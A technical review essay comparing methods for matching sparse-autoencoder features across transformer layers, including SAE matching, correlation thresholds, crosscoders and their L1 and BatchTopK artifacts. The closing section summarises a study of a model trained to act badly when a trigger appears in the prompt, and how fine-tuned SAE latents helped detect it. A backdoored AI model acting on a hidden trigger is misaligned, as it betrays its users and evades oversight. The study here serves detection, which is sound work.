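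Balagansky and colleagues meant folding to account for the growth of activations between layers. In the decoder part of the distance, it can't do that. If decoder vectors have length 1 before folding, the best pairing afterwards maximizes

Σᵢ θᵢ φ_π(i) cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

where φ stands for the thresholds at the later layer. Doubling all of those thresholds doubles every term and leaves the best pairing unchanged.

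Folding gives more weight to latents with high thresholds. In the earlier example, the cosines with b₁ and b₂ were 0.9 and 0.6 for a₁, and 0.8 and 0.1 for a₂. The Hungarian algorithm paired b₁ with a₂, even though b₁ was a₁'s closest match. If a₁ has a threshold of 4 and the others have thresholds of 1, pairing a₁ with b₁ gives a total of 4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.7, while the alternative gives 4 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 3.2. The algorithm then pairs a₁ with b₁. Folding improved the matches in practice, and this may be part of the reason.

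To judge the matches, Balagansky and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the published descriptions, written by GPT-4o, of each pair of matched latents and had it label the pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually over about the next five layers. But before layer 10, GPT-4o mini labelled almost no pairs "same", even between adjacent layers.

They attribute this mainly to sparsity. The average number of active latents varies across the first five SAEs (102, 108, 141, 59 and 125). When they chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. But uneven sparsity can't explain why matches labelled "same" were still rare in layers 5 to 9, where the SAEs all averaged between 68 and 73 active latents.

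Their other suggestion, that early latents are harder to describe, fits the evidence better. Matched latents in early layers still fired together some of the time, so poor descriptions may have hidden real matches.

The most informative test for drift was designed for a different purpose, removing layers from the model. It encodes the activations at one layer, passes each latent's activation to its partner in the next layer's SAE, and decodes with that SAE. The output then replaces the next layer's activations. From layer 10 on, this replacement did little damage to the model's predictions. But decoding with the earlier layer's own SAE, without any matching, worked at least as well.

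If features had rotated substantially between the two layers, the later decoder directions should have reconstructed the later activations better than the earlier directions did. They did not, so either features rotate little from one layer to the next or matching errors cancelled the benefit.

### Pairing latents by when they fire

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared activations instead. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and a public collection of SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer. For every pair of latents in adjacent layers, they computed the Pearson correlation between their activations. A latent "passes through" if at least one latent in the next layer correlates with it at 0.95 or more. Otherwise it "disappears", and a latent with no such match in the previous layer "appears".

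By this criterion, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers. Some last longer, such as a latent for the word "panic" that persists through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step.

A correlation of 0.95 is a strict requirement for latents that rarely fire. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on a small set of tokens, and its successor fires equally strongly on 90% of them and nowhere else. Their correlation is about √0.9, or 0.949, so a 0.95 threshold counts the first latent as having disappeared and the second as new, although they differ on only a tenth of the first latent's tokens. Absorption could easily make a general latent miss that many tokens.

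One experimenter set the threshold by hand, looking at random pairs of latents near a given correlation, along with descriptions by GPT-3.5, and deciding whether the two latents meant the same thing. The experimenter raised or lowered the threshold based on these judgments until it settled near 0.95.

But the descriptions were often wrong. GPT-3.5 described one latent as responding to words about padding or cushioning, when it responded to "pad" and "pads". That latent's successor, which had a correlation of 0.99 with it, was described as being about objects with flat surfaces. Mistakes like this make identical latents look different, which raises the threshold.

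SAEs trained on the same layer might not meet this standard either. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70m, even the stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 with their counterparts from another seed. At a threshold of 0.95, at least half of them would have "disappeared" even within the same layer. The GPT-2 SAEs may replicate better, because they use an L1 penalty and Lim and colleagues used TopK. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat the figure of more than half as a measurement of the model.

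The trend with depth is harder to dismiss. In Gerasimov and colleagues' survey of GPT-2, latents became more reproducible between layers 4 and 10, whereas Balcells and colleagues found that more of them disappear late. Seed effects alone would predict the opposite, so something in the later layers probably does change faster. (The two studies used different types of SAE, which weakens this argument somewhat.)

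Rare latents are also a problem because some correlations may be based on very little data. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of all pairs fired together on ten tokens or fewer. Increasing the data to 100 million tokens changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average, but nearly all of them are close to zero, so this average could hide larger changes in the few high ones.

Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the missing features were still in the residual stream but the next layer's SAE had failed to represent them. They measured the part of that layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct along the missing latent's decoder direction from the earlier layer. They found no sign of the features there and concluded that they probably no longer existed, perhaps because they had split or merged.

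This conclusion goes too far, because the next SAE may reconstruct a feature without having a latent for it. Suppose the SAE at one layer has a latent for blue squares and the next SAE has separate latents for "blue" and "square". The second SAE reconstructs blue squares with no error, but neither of its latents matches the old one, since each also fires on many other things. The feature would seem to have vanished from the model, although its direction could still be present at full strength. Measuring the whole residual stream along the old direction would have been a better test.

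They also report that some features become more specialized with depth. A latent at layer 5 responded to "special" in several contexts, while a related one at layer 7 responded to it in the titles of law enforcement officials. The model may have computed something more specific, or the later SAE may have split a feature that didn't change, since larger activations can favour several narrow latents over one broad one.

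### Why the two studies give different impressions

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies count matches. SAE Match pairs every latent with another, so it can't register a latent as having disappeared. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one. Latents without a counterpart, which Paulo and Belrose call "orphans", get paired with unrelated ones.

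Balagansky and colleagues tracked persistence over several layers by scoring "different" as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "same" as 3, then averaging the scores. Like the mean matched cosine between seeds, this average can hide a split between features that stayed the same and features matched to unrelated ones.

The thresholds also differ, so two latents with a correlation of 0.90 and nearly identical descriptions would count as the same feature in one study, but as one feature disappearing and a new one appearing in the other study.

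The choice of similarity measure can reverse the trend across layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared decoder directions in the same collection of GPT-2 SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used. At layer 0, 87% of latents had no match at layer 1 with a cosine of at least 0.3. That share fell to 16% between layers 1 and 2, and 60–70% of latents persisted at later transitions. The largest change by decoder direction is therefore between layers 0 and 1, whereas by correlation latents pass through most often in the early layers.

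Both results can be true. The layer 0 SAE reads the residual stream before the first block, when it contains only the token and position embeddings. If the first block adds a large vector that depends mostly on the token, the latents for "panic" before and after the block will fire on the same tokens but have very different directions. The feature then persists by the input criterion but is mostly new by the direction criterion.

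Cho and colleagues also compared the 50-dimensional subspaces in which the decoder directions vary most. They averaged the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, which gives 1 for identical subspaces. Between layers 0 and 1 the average was 0.26. Two unrelated subspaces of this size in 768 dimensions would average about 0.22, so the main directions of the two dictionaries are almost unrelated. At the next transitions the average was above 0.9. Because the change between layers 0 and 1 is shared across features, a low cosine there is little evidence about any one feature.

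Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compared several measures on the same latents. Their own method represents a latent by the tokens that activate it most and compares the model's activations on those tokens, all taken from one of the two layers. A language model then judged whether the matched latents had similar meanings:

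| Layers compared | Squared distance between decoders | Cosine between decoders | Activations on top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 56% | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 22% | 20% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 17% | 20% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 7% | 10% | 34% |

The three measures nearly agree for GPT-2 and differ widely for Gemma. Cao and colleagues blame decoder comparisons in general, arguing that SAEs at different layers learn to reconstruct different distributions. A simpler explanation is that their GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, while their Gemma SAEs reconstruct the outputs of individual MLPs. No skip connection carries one MLP's output into the next MLP's output, so there is little reason to expect the Gemma SAEs' decoder directions to agree across layers. The low decoder figures for Gemma are therefore weak evidence of drift in the residual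 stream.

The evaluation also favours their method, because the judge read descriptions based on which tokens activate a latent, and the method uses the same kind of information to match latents. Some independent support came from volunteers, who compared latents for single-digit addition within one layer of Gemma and preferred the matches based on activations. For these latents, a grid of sums shows exactly what each one responds to.

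Cao and colleagues also checked how well the model's activations could be reconstructed with each latent replaced by its match. Reconstruction quality hardly distinguished good matches from bad ones, so it is poor evidence that individual features kept their identity. At layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the best method explained 98.66% of the variance, and 68% of its matches had similar meanings. A method based on estimated effects explained 98.63%, but only 9% of its matches had similar meanings.

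Matching distant layers through a chain of adjacent ones can make features seem even shorter-lived. From layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2, 22% of pairs were similar with direct matching, but only 7% were when six one-layer matchings were composed. One wrong match in the chain leads to an unrelated latent, and later steps can't correct it. Chaining isn't always worse, though. From layer 12 to layer 25 of Gemma, it gave 11%, compared with 7% for direct matching.

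### What matching by chance would produce

A best match needs a stricter chance level than a single pair does. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The probability that it exceeds t is roughly e^(−dt²/2), so among F random directions, about Fe^(−dt²/2) exceed t. This number drops to 1 at

t = √(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, t is 0.16. The average best match is slightly lower, about 0.14. Doubling the dictionary size only raises t from 0.159 to 0.165. The number of dimensions matters a lot more, and t is 0.09 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

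This formula assumes that decoder directions spread evenly over the whole space, which they don't. If they effectively filled 450 dimensions, t would be 0.21, and if they filled 100, it would be 0.44. A better test keeps the trained dictionaries and scrambles only the pairing. Li did this with SAEs from different seeds by giving each latent another latent's match. That breaks the correspondence but also removes the advantage of choosing the best match from thousands. Lim and colleagues kept that advantage by randomly rotating a whole dictionary and matching it again, but the rotation also moves any subspace that the two dictionaries share out of alignment. A study could run both tests.

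Cho and colleagues scored persistence against random pairs of vectors. Between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2, single-token latents, which respond to a single word and its variants, scored 10.7 standard deviations above the average random pair. The remaining latents, which they call polysemantic, scored 4.0. They conclude that single-token latents keep their directions better.

If these scores describe best matches, as the rest of their analysis suggests, random pairs are too weak a comparison. The largest of 24,576 draws from a normal distribution is about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the polysemantic latents' score of 4.0 would be about what unrelated directions produce. The score of 10.7 would still be well beyond chance.

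Neither score is easy to convert into an angle. For random directions in 768 dimensions, even a cosine of 1 is only 28 standard deviations above the mean. Cho and colleagues report pairs above 50 standard deviations, so their random pairs must vary less than random directions would. The high-scoring pairs had similar descriptions, and many were latents for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott", so a high score seems to indicate a real correspondence.

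Beating chance is an easy test for dictionaries from neighbouring layers, because the skip connection means they should be related. Chance can serve as the null hypothesis for a claim that a feature persists, but anyone claiming that it drifted has to reject the hypothesis that its direction stayed the same and only the estimates differ.

### What an untrained model would produce

Random directions also don't reflect what a transformer's design and input text would produce without any learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. One copy kept the trained embeddings, another randomized them too, and a third used the model's weights from before training.

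For the largest model, automatic descriptions predicted where latents fired about as well in the random copies as in the trained model. The gap was larger in small models. In a control, the trained model received a new random embedding for every token occurrence, and the scores fell close to chance. The scores therefore seem to depend more on consistent token embeddings than on trained weights.

The one clear difference was that latents in the trained model became less tied to individual tokens with depth, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer.

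A random copy keeps its skip connections, so its features could persist between layers too. It could also show drift. Heap and colleagues point out that if activations have the form x = Dz, with sparse strengths z, multiplying them by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same strengths and new directions. With a skip connection, the result is

x + Wx = (D + WD)z

An SAE at the next layer could then learn latents that fire on exactly the same tokens as before but have rotated decoder directions. If W is random and its output is 0.55 times as long as its input, each direction rotates by about 29°, as much as in Oskin's trained models. Real blocks aren't linear, but the example shows that a feature can keep firing on the same inputs while its direction drifts, even in an untrained model.

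LLM judges might not expose the problem. If latents in a random copy mostly respond to single tokens, two matched latents could easily have the same description, and SAE Match's evaluation would label them "same".

Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each layer but did not match them across layers, and no study seems to have used random transformers as a baseline for such matching. Such a baseline would also require retraining the SAEs on the random transformer, because Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights. Otherwise, poor replication could make the untrained model's features appear to change faster.

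### Retraining on the same layer

None of these matching studies appears to include the most important comparison, between SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. Each also lacks others:

| Study | What it compared with | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Balagansky and colleagues | Pairing latents by their position in the dictionary; decoding without matching | The option of leaving a latent unmatched |
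| Balcells and colleagues | Ten times as many tokens; the next SAE's reconstruction error | The whole residual stream along the old direction |
| Cho and colleagues | Random pairs of vectors | The best match among all random directions |
| Cao and colleagues | Other matching methods | A judge that doesn't rely on the activating tokens |

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) illustrates why the seeds must be chosen carefully. It compares SAEs from language models before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1–3.9% of latents were each other's best match with a cosine of at least 0.7. Between the original and lightly pruned models, 50–80% were. The paper treats the first range as a floor, which the second exceeds by a factor of 18 to 29.

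An SAE trained on a pruned model shouldn't match one trained on the unpruned model better than two SAEs trained on the unpruned model match each other. The comparison across models used the same seed for both, so the shared starting weights probably produced many of the extra matches.

SAE Match could have the same problem, because all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one seed. Its results are some evidence against a strong effect. If the shared seed had kept corresponding latents in the same positions, pairing each latent with the one at the same index should have worked well, but Balagansky and colleagues tried this and found large distances at every layer. The seed may still have influenced individual directions, and only retraining the SAEs can show how much.

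A same-layer comparison would also allow a rough correction for estimation error. Suppose each estimated direction equals the true one plus an error that is independent of the errors in other estimates and, on average, favours no direction. If two estimates of a feature have a cosine of R₁ at the first layer and R₂ at the second, the expected cosine between estimates from different layers is about

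c √(R₁R₂)

where c is the true cosine. If the measured value is 0.72, with R₁ = 0.8 and R₂ = 0.9, then c is about 0.72/√0.72 = 0.85. The angle is 32° rather than the 44° that the raw cosine suggests. If the measured value were 0.85, c would be 1, and there would be no sign of drift at all.

The correction depends on matching each latent to the right partner. Cao and colleagues prove that if no estimated distance is off by more than ε, and the true best match is closer than the runner-up by more than 2ε, then the closest latent in the estimates is the correct one. The same rule works for cosines. If errors reach 0.05, a best match of 0.80 and a runner-up of 0.78 are too close to identify the feature's successor, because another seed could easily reverse their order.

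## Training one dictionary on several layers

If one dictionary covers every layer, each latent keeps the same index throughout, so researchers don't have to match latents between layers. Designs for such dictionaries differ in what they hold fixed from layer to layer, and so in how drift would show up.

| Design | What the layers share | How drift would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Each latent's direction | One latent switches off and another switches on |
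| Crosscoder | Each latent's activation on a token | The latent's decoder direction changes between layers |
| SAE fine-tuned from one layer to the next | The starting weights | The latent's direction moves during fine-tuning |

All three still depend on the random seed, since a second training run could learn different latents.

### One direction at every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a single TopK SAE on a model's whole residual stream, treating the activations from each layer as separate training examples. They did this for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and for three other models, mostly with 32 latents active at a time. On a single prompt, most latents were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later layers for that token, since components persist in the residual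 stream.

To measure this, they turned each latent's activations on a token into a distribution over layers. If h(ℓ) is the latent's activation at layer ℓ, that layer gets the probability

P(ℓ) = h(ℓ) / Σ h(ℓ′)

The variance of the layer number is zero if a latent is active at only one layer. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance for a single latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, so most latents weren't tied to particular layers. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1–10% of its pooled variance.

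The second figure is easier to interpret alongside some simple cases. In a 12-layer model, activity spread evenly over all layers has a variance of 11.9. A latent that is equally active at two neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.25 on that token, or 2% of the total, and one equally active at four has a variance of 1.25, or 10%. If every latent switched on at a random layer and stayed on to the end, the figure would be about 60%. The result is therefore consistent with latents lasting for a few layers, but it rules out the lasting activity that Lawson and colleagues expected.

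Drift would produce this pattern. If a feature turns by 29° per layer, as concepts did in Oskin's models, and always turns in the same plane, its cosine with its original direction falls to 0.87 after one layer, 0.53 after two and 0.05 after three. A latent with a fixed direction would stop detecting the feature within three layers.

TopK can also switch a latent off when its feature hasn't drifted. Lawson and colleagues scaled activations to unit variance, so if the norm of the residual stream doubles, a component written earlier becomes half as large after scaling. Suppose a latent's activation is 1 at layer 5, and the weakest of the 32 active latents always has an activation of 0.6. Once the norm has doubled, the first latent's activation is 0.5 and TopK sets it to zero, even though the feature is just as strong in the unscaled stream. Measuring the unscaled stream along the latent's direction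 would distinguish this artifact from real drift.

Lawson and colleagues tested whether the switching came from a change shared by all features. They used the tuned lens, a linear map (plus a constant) fitted separately for each layer, which converts that layer's activations into a form the model's final layer can turn into a prediction. They applied it before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder. If a shared linear change explained the switching, latents should then have stayed active across more layers.

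On single tokens they did, but only modestly. Pooled over tokens, the 54–88% fell to 37–41%, meaning latents became more tied to particular layers. Lawson and colleagues call their findings "qualitatively similar", which is fair for the main result, since latents still didn't persist through the model. But the tuned lens is a limited test of shared drift because it is fitted to predict the model's output, not to map each feature onto its later direction, and it can change the angles between features.

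They also considered joining all the layers' activations into one long vector, which is close to how a crosscoder works. They rejected the idea because one set of latent activations for the whole stack can't show whether a latent switches on or off between layers. They also doubted that one set would suit a token position whose content changes as attention brings in context.

### A direction for each layer

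A crosscoder accepts this limitation in exchange for letting directions change. Lindsey and colleagues compute the latent activations f from the activations aˡ of all layers l together, and then reconstruct each layer with its own decoder:

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_encˡ aˡ + b_enc)

âˡ = W_decˡ f + b_decˡ

With wᵢˡ for latent i's decoder vector at layer l, training minimises

Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖wᵢˡ‖

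The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, so a latent with vectors of length 1 at four layers counts as 4, the same as four separate latents in four SAEs. Joining the four vectors into one would give a length of √4 = 2, which would lower the penalty for spreading a latent over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly to make the loss comparable to that of ordinary SAEs.

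A crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, so the layers must share a lot of linearly related structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones on either side, often with a gradual decline. Many had substantial vectors at most or all layers.

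Their examples of how directions behave fall into three types:

- The direction drifts over about the same range of layers as the vector's length declines.
- The direction is fairly stable wherever the vector has an appreciable length.
- The latent persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly.

In a more representative random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they also drifted substantially, even at layers where the decoder vectors stayed long. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this drift with plots of individual latents rather than an average angle. They conclude that the skip connections don't simply relay these features, but they describe the note as preliminary, comparable to results presented at a lab meeting.

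The third type is the best evidence of drift, because a short vector's direction is hard to estimate. A perpendicular error of length 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by about 6°, but it turns one of length 0.1 by 45°. Some of the apparent drift in the first type could therefore be error in estimating direction, which grows as the latent's vector gets shorter.

To measure how much of the drift is estimation error, a researcher would need to train a second crosscoder, pair its latents with those of the first by their activations, and compare the directions of each pair at the same layer.

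### What happens at an MLP

To look for the source of new features, Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Its encoder read only the stream, but its decoder reconstructed both. The relative lengths of the decoder vectors separated the latents into three groups: those found only in the stream, only in the output, and in both. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the output-only latents as newly computed features.

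They then looked at latents with 30–70% of their decoder length in the MLP's output. The directions in the stream and in the output were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied a lot between latents. From this, they suggest that MLPs relay many features along a different axis, and that this may explain the drift across layers.

The experiment compares the stream with the MLP's output, not with the stream after that output is added. If the MLP adds a perpendicular vector m times as long as the feature's original vector, the feature's direction in the stream turns by arctan m. Shares of 30–70% correspond to m between 0.43 and 2.3, or turns of 23° to 67°, if the crosscoder received both sets of activations at their original scale. If training rescaled them to a common size and the MLP's output was originally a fifth as large as the stream, the turns would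 be only 5° to 25°. A low cosine between the stream and the MLP's output is therefore compatible with very little drift.

The result also doesn't show that the MLP relayed the feature, because the MLP might have responded to something else active on the same tokens.

### What a crosscoder's decoder direction measures

For a single latent, ignoring the penalty and the other latents, the decoder vector that best reconstructs layer l is

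wˡ = E[f aˡ] / E[f²]

where E is an average over tokens. This is the layer's average activation, weighted by the latent's activation. It includes anything at that layer that tends to accompany the latent, whatever wrote it there.

In the earlier example, the stream contains d at one layer and d + 0.75u at a later one. The crosscoder's decoder directions for the two layers would differ by 37°, although d never changed. If the later layer adds u on only half of the tokens where d is active, and no other latent represents u, the later decoder vector is d + 0.375u. This vector is 21° from d and matches neither the tokens with u nor those without it.

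So the evidence only partly justifies the conclusion that features aren't simply relayed. The feature must have gained a new component or had part of it replaced, but the original component could still be relayed unchanged.

A crosscoder's decoder vectors have lengths as well as directions, so they can be used to check whether a block only added a new component to a feature or also cancelled part of the old one. The vectors d + 0.75u and 0.8d + 0.6u point in the same direction, but the dot product with d is 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, where a block has cancelled a fifth of the old component. A study could report this dot product at every layer after undoing any rescaling of the layers. The L1 penalty also shortens decoder vectors, which would make the old component look weaker than it is.

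*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, provides some evidence that decoder cosines respond to real rotation. The researchers generated artificial activations for two "models" from known features, some shared and some exclusive to one model. When they rotated the shared features further between the models, the decoder cosines fell. A harder test would leave a feature's direction unchanged, add a companion feature at the later layer, and measure how much rotation the crosscoder shows.

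### Features that seem to start or stop

A decoder vector near zero at some layer doesn't always mean that a crosscoder latent is absent there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent falsely appear absent. They compared one layer of a base model with the same layer of its chat-tuned version, so each latent had one decoder vector per model. They focused on latents whose vector was near zero in the base model, which earlier work had taken to be concepts learned during chat-tuning.

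They call the first problem complete shrinkage. To see how it applies to layers, suppose a latent's activation is 1 whenever its feature is present, and the feature's vector has length s at a given layer. The penalty reduces the decoder length at that layer to s − λ/2, or to zero if s is less than λ/2, just as it shrinks activations in an ordinary SAE. With λ = 0.5, a feature with lengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at three layers gets decoder lengths of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The feature seems to be missing from the third layer, although it is weakly present there.

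In this simple case, the penalty shortens the vector without changing its direction, so the error mainly affects claims about where a feature starts or stops.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, each of which has a decoder vector in only one model. Suppose a shared latent has activation α and decoder vectors w¹ and w². Its penalty is proportional to

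α(‖w¹‖ + ‖w²‖)

Two separate latents with activation α, one with w¹ and the other with w², have the same total penalty and reconstruction as the shared latent, so the L1 loss does not favor sharing.

An 18-layer crosscoder could split a persistent feature in the same way, with one latent for layers 1 to 9 and another for layers 10 to 18. A researcher would conclude that the model dropped one feature after layer 9 and computed another at layer 10.

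Decoupling can even use fewer latents when a feature is active on different inputs at different layers. Suppose a feature is present at both an early and a late layer on most of its tokens, only at the early layer on some, and only at the late layer on others. A faithful description needs three latents, one for each case. Two latents, one for each layer, achieve the same loss and free the third to represent something else. Attention keeps bringing in context, so features probably gain and lose inputs with depth. Decoupling could therefore be more common between layers than between a model and its fine-tuned version.

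The toy model by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fits this account. When features rarely occurred in both models at once, the crosscoder represented them as model-exclusive, even though both models' features came from a common pool.

### Detecting and reducing these errors

Minder and colleagues check whether a latent that seems exclusive to one model is really missing from the other. They take its decoder vector w from the model where it is long and find the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits a set of vectors y from the other model:

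β = Σ f(x) w·y(x) / (‖w‖² Σ f(x)²)

They do this once with y as the crosscoder's reconstruction error (excluding the latent's own contribution) and once with y as its reconstruction. Dividing each β by the first model's β for the same y gives two ratios. A high error ratio indicates complete shrinkage, where the feature is present in the activations but missing from the reconstruction. A high reconstruction ratio indicates decoupling, where other latents already supply the feature.

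In Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 latents of an L1 crosscoder seemed exclusive to the chat model. By this method, 67% of them were falsely identified as exclusive, with a ratio above 0.6. Across five model pairs, the false share ranged from about 50% to 98%.

Minder and colleagues recommend training with BatchTopK instead. It has no penalty on decoder length, so it doesn't force weak vectors to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because only a limited number of latents can be active, and two separate latents use two of those places where a shared latent would use one. On Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder found 134 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, and only one was false. For the other pairs, at most 13% were false, though the crosscoder found no exclusive latents for two of them.

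Both problems follow from the form of the L1 loss, which is the same whether the decoders belong to different models or different layers. The results from the 18-layer model could therefore have both problems, although nobody seems to have measured how often they occur between layers. The MLP experiment may be affected too, because it uses decoder length to separate relayed features from new ones. Minder and colleagues found that a similar three-way division of features between models was largely an artifact of the loss.

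The two ratios would need to be changed before being used between layers. Calculating them involves looking for a feature in one model along its direction in the other. This is reasonable for a model and its chat version because most shared features point almost the same way in both. A comparison between layers can't assume this, because it is meant to test whether the direction changes. If a feature turned by 60° and kept its length, β would be 0.5. At 90°, β would be zero, and the test would wrongly count the feature as absent.

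It would be better to fit a whole vector, E[f y]/E[f²], to the later layer's reconstruction error. A long vector would mean the crosscoder had missed something that occurs with the latent at that layer, whatever its direction. Fitting the same kind of vector to the reconstruction would show whether other latents had reconstructed it instead. Neither fit could distinguish the feature itself from something else that occurs with it.

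BatchTopK also has a bias. Minder and colleagues point out that it favors a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that lowers it by 1 in a single model. The bias is stronger with 18 layers, because a reduction of just 0.06 per layer adds up to 1.08.

A BatchTopK crosscoder could create false drift. Suppose one feature exists only at early layers, a different feature exists only at late layers, and the two are active on nearly the same tokens. Because BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, the crosscoder merges the two features into one latent, whose decoder direction then turns sharply where the second feature begins. An L1 crosscoder could make the opposite mistake and split a single feature in two. If one crosscoder shows a rotation and the other shows two latents, neither result is enough to establish drift.

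A shortage of latents also affects which features a crosscoder represents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that a latent shared by two models incurs twice the penalty but gives twice the benefit, so training favors shared latents when latents are scarce. In the real models they studied, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in unrelated contexts. A latent that spans 18 layers would have an even larger advantage. Single-layer latents may then be mixtures of several short-lived features, and a sample of crosscoder latents may make features look more persistent than they are.

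Minder and colleagues train a crosscoder on two models and start each latent with the same decoder vector for both. In a crosscoder trained on several layers, this initialization could keep a latent's decoder directions artificially similar across layers, especially if the latent changes little during training. A drift study should therefore start each layer's decoder from independent random weights.

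### Latents that read only a few layers

A crosscoder latent can have long decoder vectors at every layer and still get its activation from only one or two of them. Demou and colleagues measured this in crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four models, using two quantities with the same form. Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder lengths over the eight layers, divided by the largest of them. For functional coherence, they set one layer's activations to zero, record the average relative change Sˡ in the latent's activation, and compute

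Σₗ Sˡ / maxₗ Sˡ

Norm coherence and functional coherence both range from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all layers matter equally. For standard crosscoders on Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged about 2.

A functional coherence of 2 can occur when exactly two layers matter, or when one layer contributes half of the activation and the other seven share the rest. Either way, many latents get most of their activation from very few layers.

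This weakens the argument that a latent represents the same feature at all eight layers because it is active on the same tokens. If the encoder reads the latent mainly from layer 9, the latent's decoder vector at layer 16 is just the average of whatever accompanies it there. In one of Demou and colleagues' crosscoders, a digit-detecting latent had a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. At most layers, its decoder directions could represent the consequences of a digit rather than the digit feature.

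The training loss allows latent i to represent different features at two layers, as long as its activation helps to reconstruct both layers. Reconstruction error is a sum of separate terms, one per layer, and each layer has its own decoder.

But low functional coherence doesn't prove that a feature is missing from the other layers. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so an encoder may need to read it only once. A researcher could test this by trying to predict the latent's activation from each layer separately. If the predictions were equally accurate at all eight layers, the information would be present in all of them, even though the crosscoder had read it from only one.

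BatchTopK doesn't solve the problem, since these crosscoders already used it. Demou and colleagues also don't seem to have rescaled each layer's activations. If they didn't, the layers with the largest activations would have dominated the loss. Lindsey and colleagues trained their 18-layer crosscoder with rescaled activations and an L1 penalty, so its functional coherence could be different.

Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways to make latents depend on more layers. They built the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, and during training they hid each layer from the encoder with 5% probability while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. A latent that reads a single layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. Together the changes roughly doubled functional coherence, although neither was enough alone. Reconstruction error fell by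 25–50% compared with a standard crosscoder. The latents with the highest coherence responded to groups of related words, such as verbs of advocacy or US states and cities.

These fmxcoders should be better at finding features that several layers represent, but they may be less suitable for measuring how those features change direction between layers. Shared components limit how much a latent's direction can vary, and hiding layers favours information that many layers repeat. Both could make features look more stable. Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per model, so their results don't show how well the directions replicate.

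### Carrying a dictionary forward by fine-tuning

Another way to keep latents aligned is to train an SAE on one set of activations and then fine-tune it on another. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with two checkpoints of a model, taken before and after it was trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Each latent kept its index, so they could compare its old and new directions directly.

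Bricken and colleagues changed the model and the text separately, because new text can turn a latent even when the model stays the same. Examples of the bad behaviour made up only 1% of the new text, but some latents turned considerably when only the text changed. To control for this, they fine-tuned the SAE along two paths, one changing the text first and the other changing the model first. They then selected latents whose cosine fell below 0.7 in the second step of both paths.

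This left 169 of about 256,000 latents. A language model judged 12% of them related to the trigger or the bad behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Steering with one of the 169 produced the bad behaviour without the trigger.

But the method also found related latents when the second model had never learned the behaviour. In that baseline, the language model flagged 17% of the selected latents and 3% of the random ones. The latents' directions had changed less, they mostly responded to single words, and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. A latent's direction can therefore change during fine-tuning because the SAE has adapted to new examples, even if the model hasn't changed in a corresponding way.

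One unrelated latent rotated in several of the experiments, all of which started from the same SAE. Bricken and colleagues suspect that it was already prone to change. Fine-tuning removes the differences that two random starting points would cause, but the result still depends on the shared starting point.

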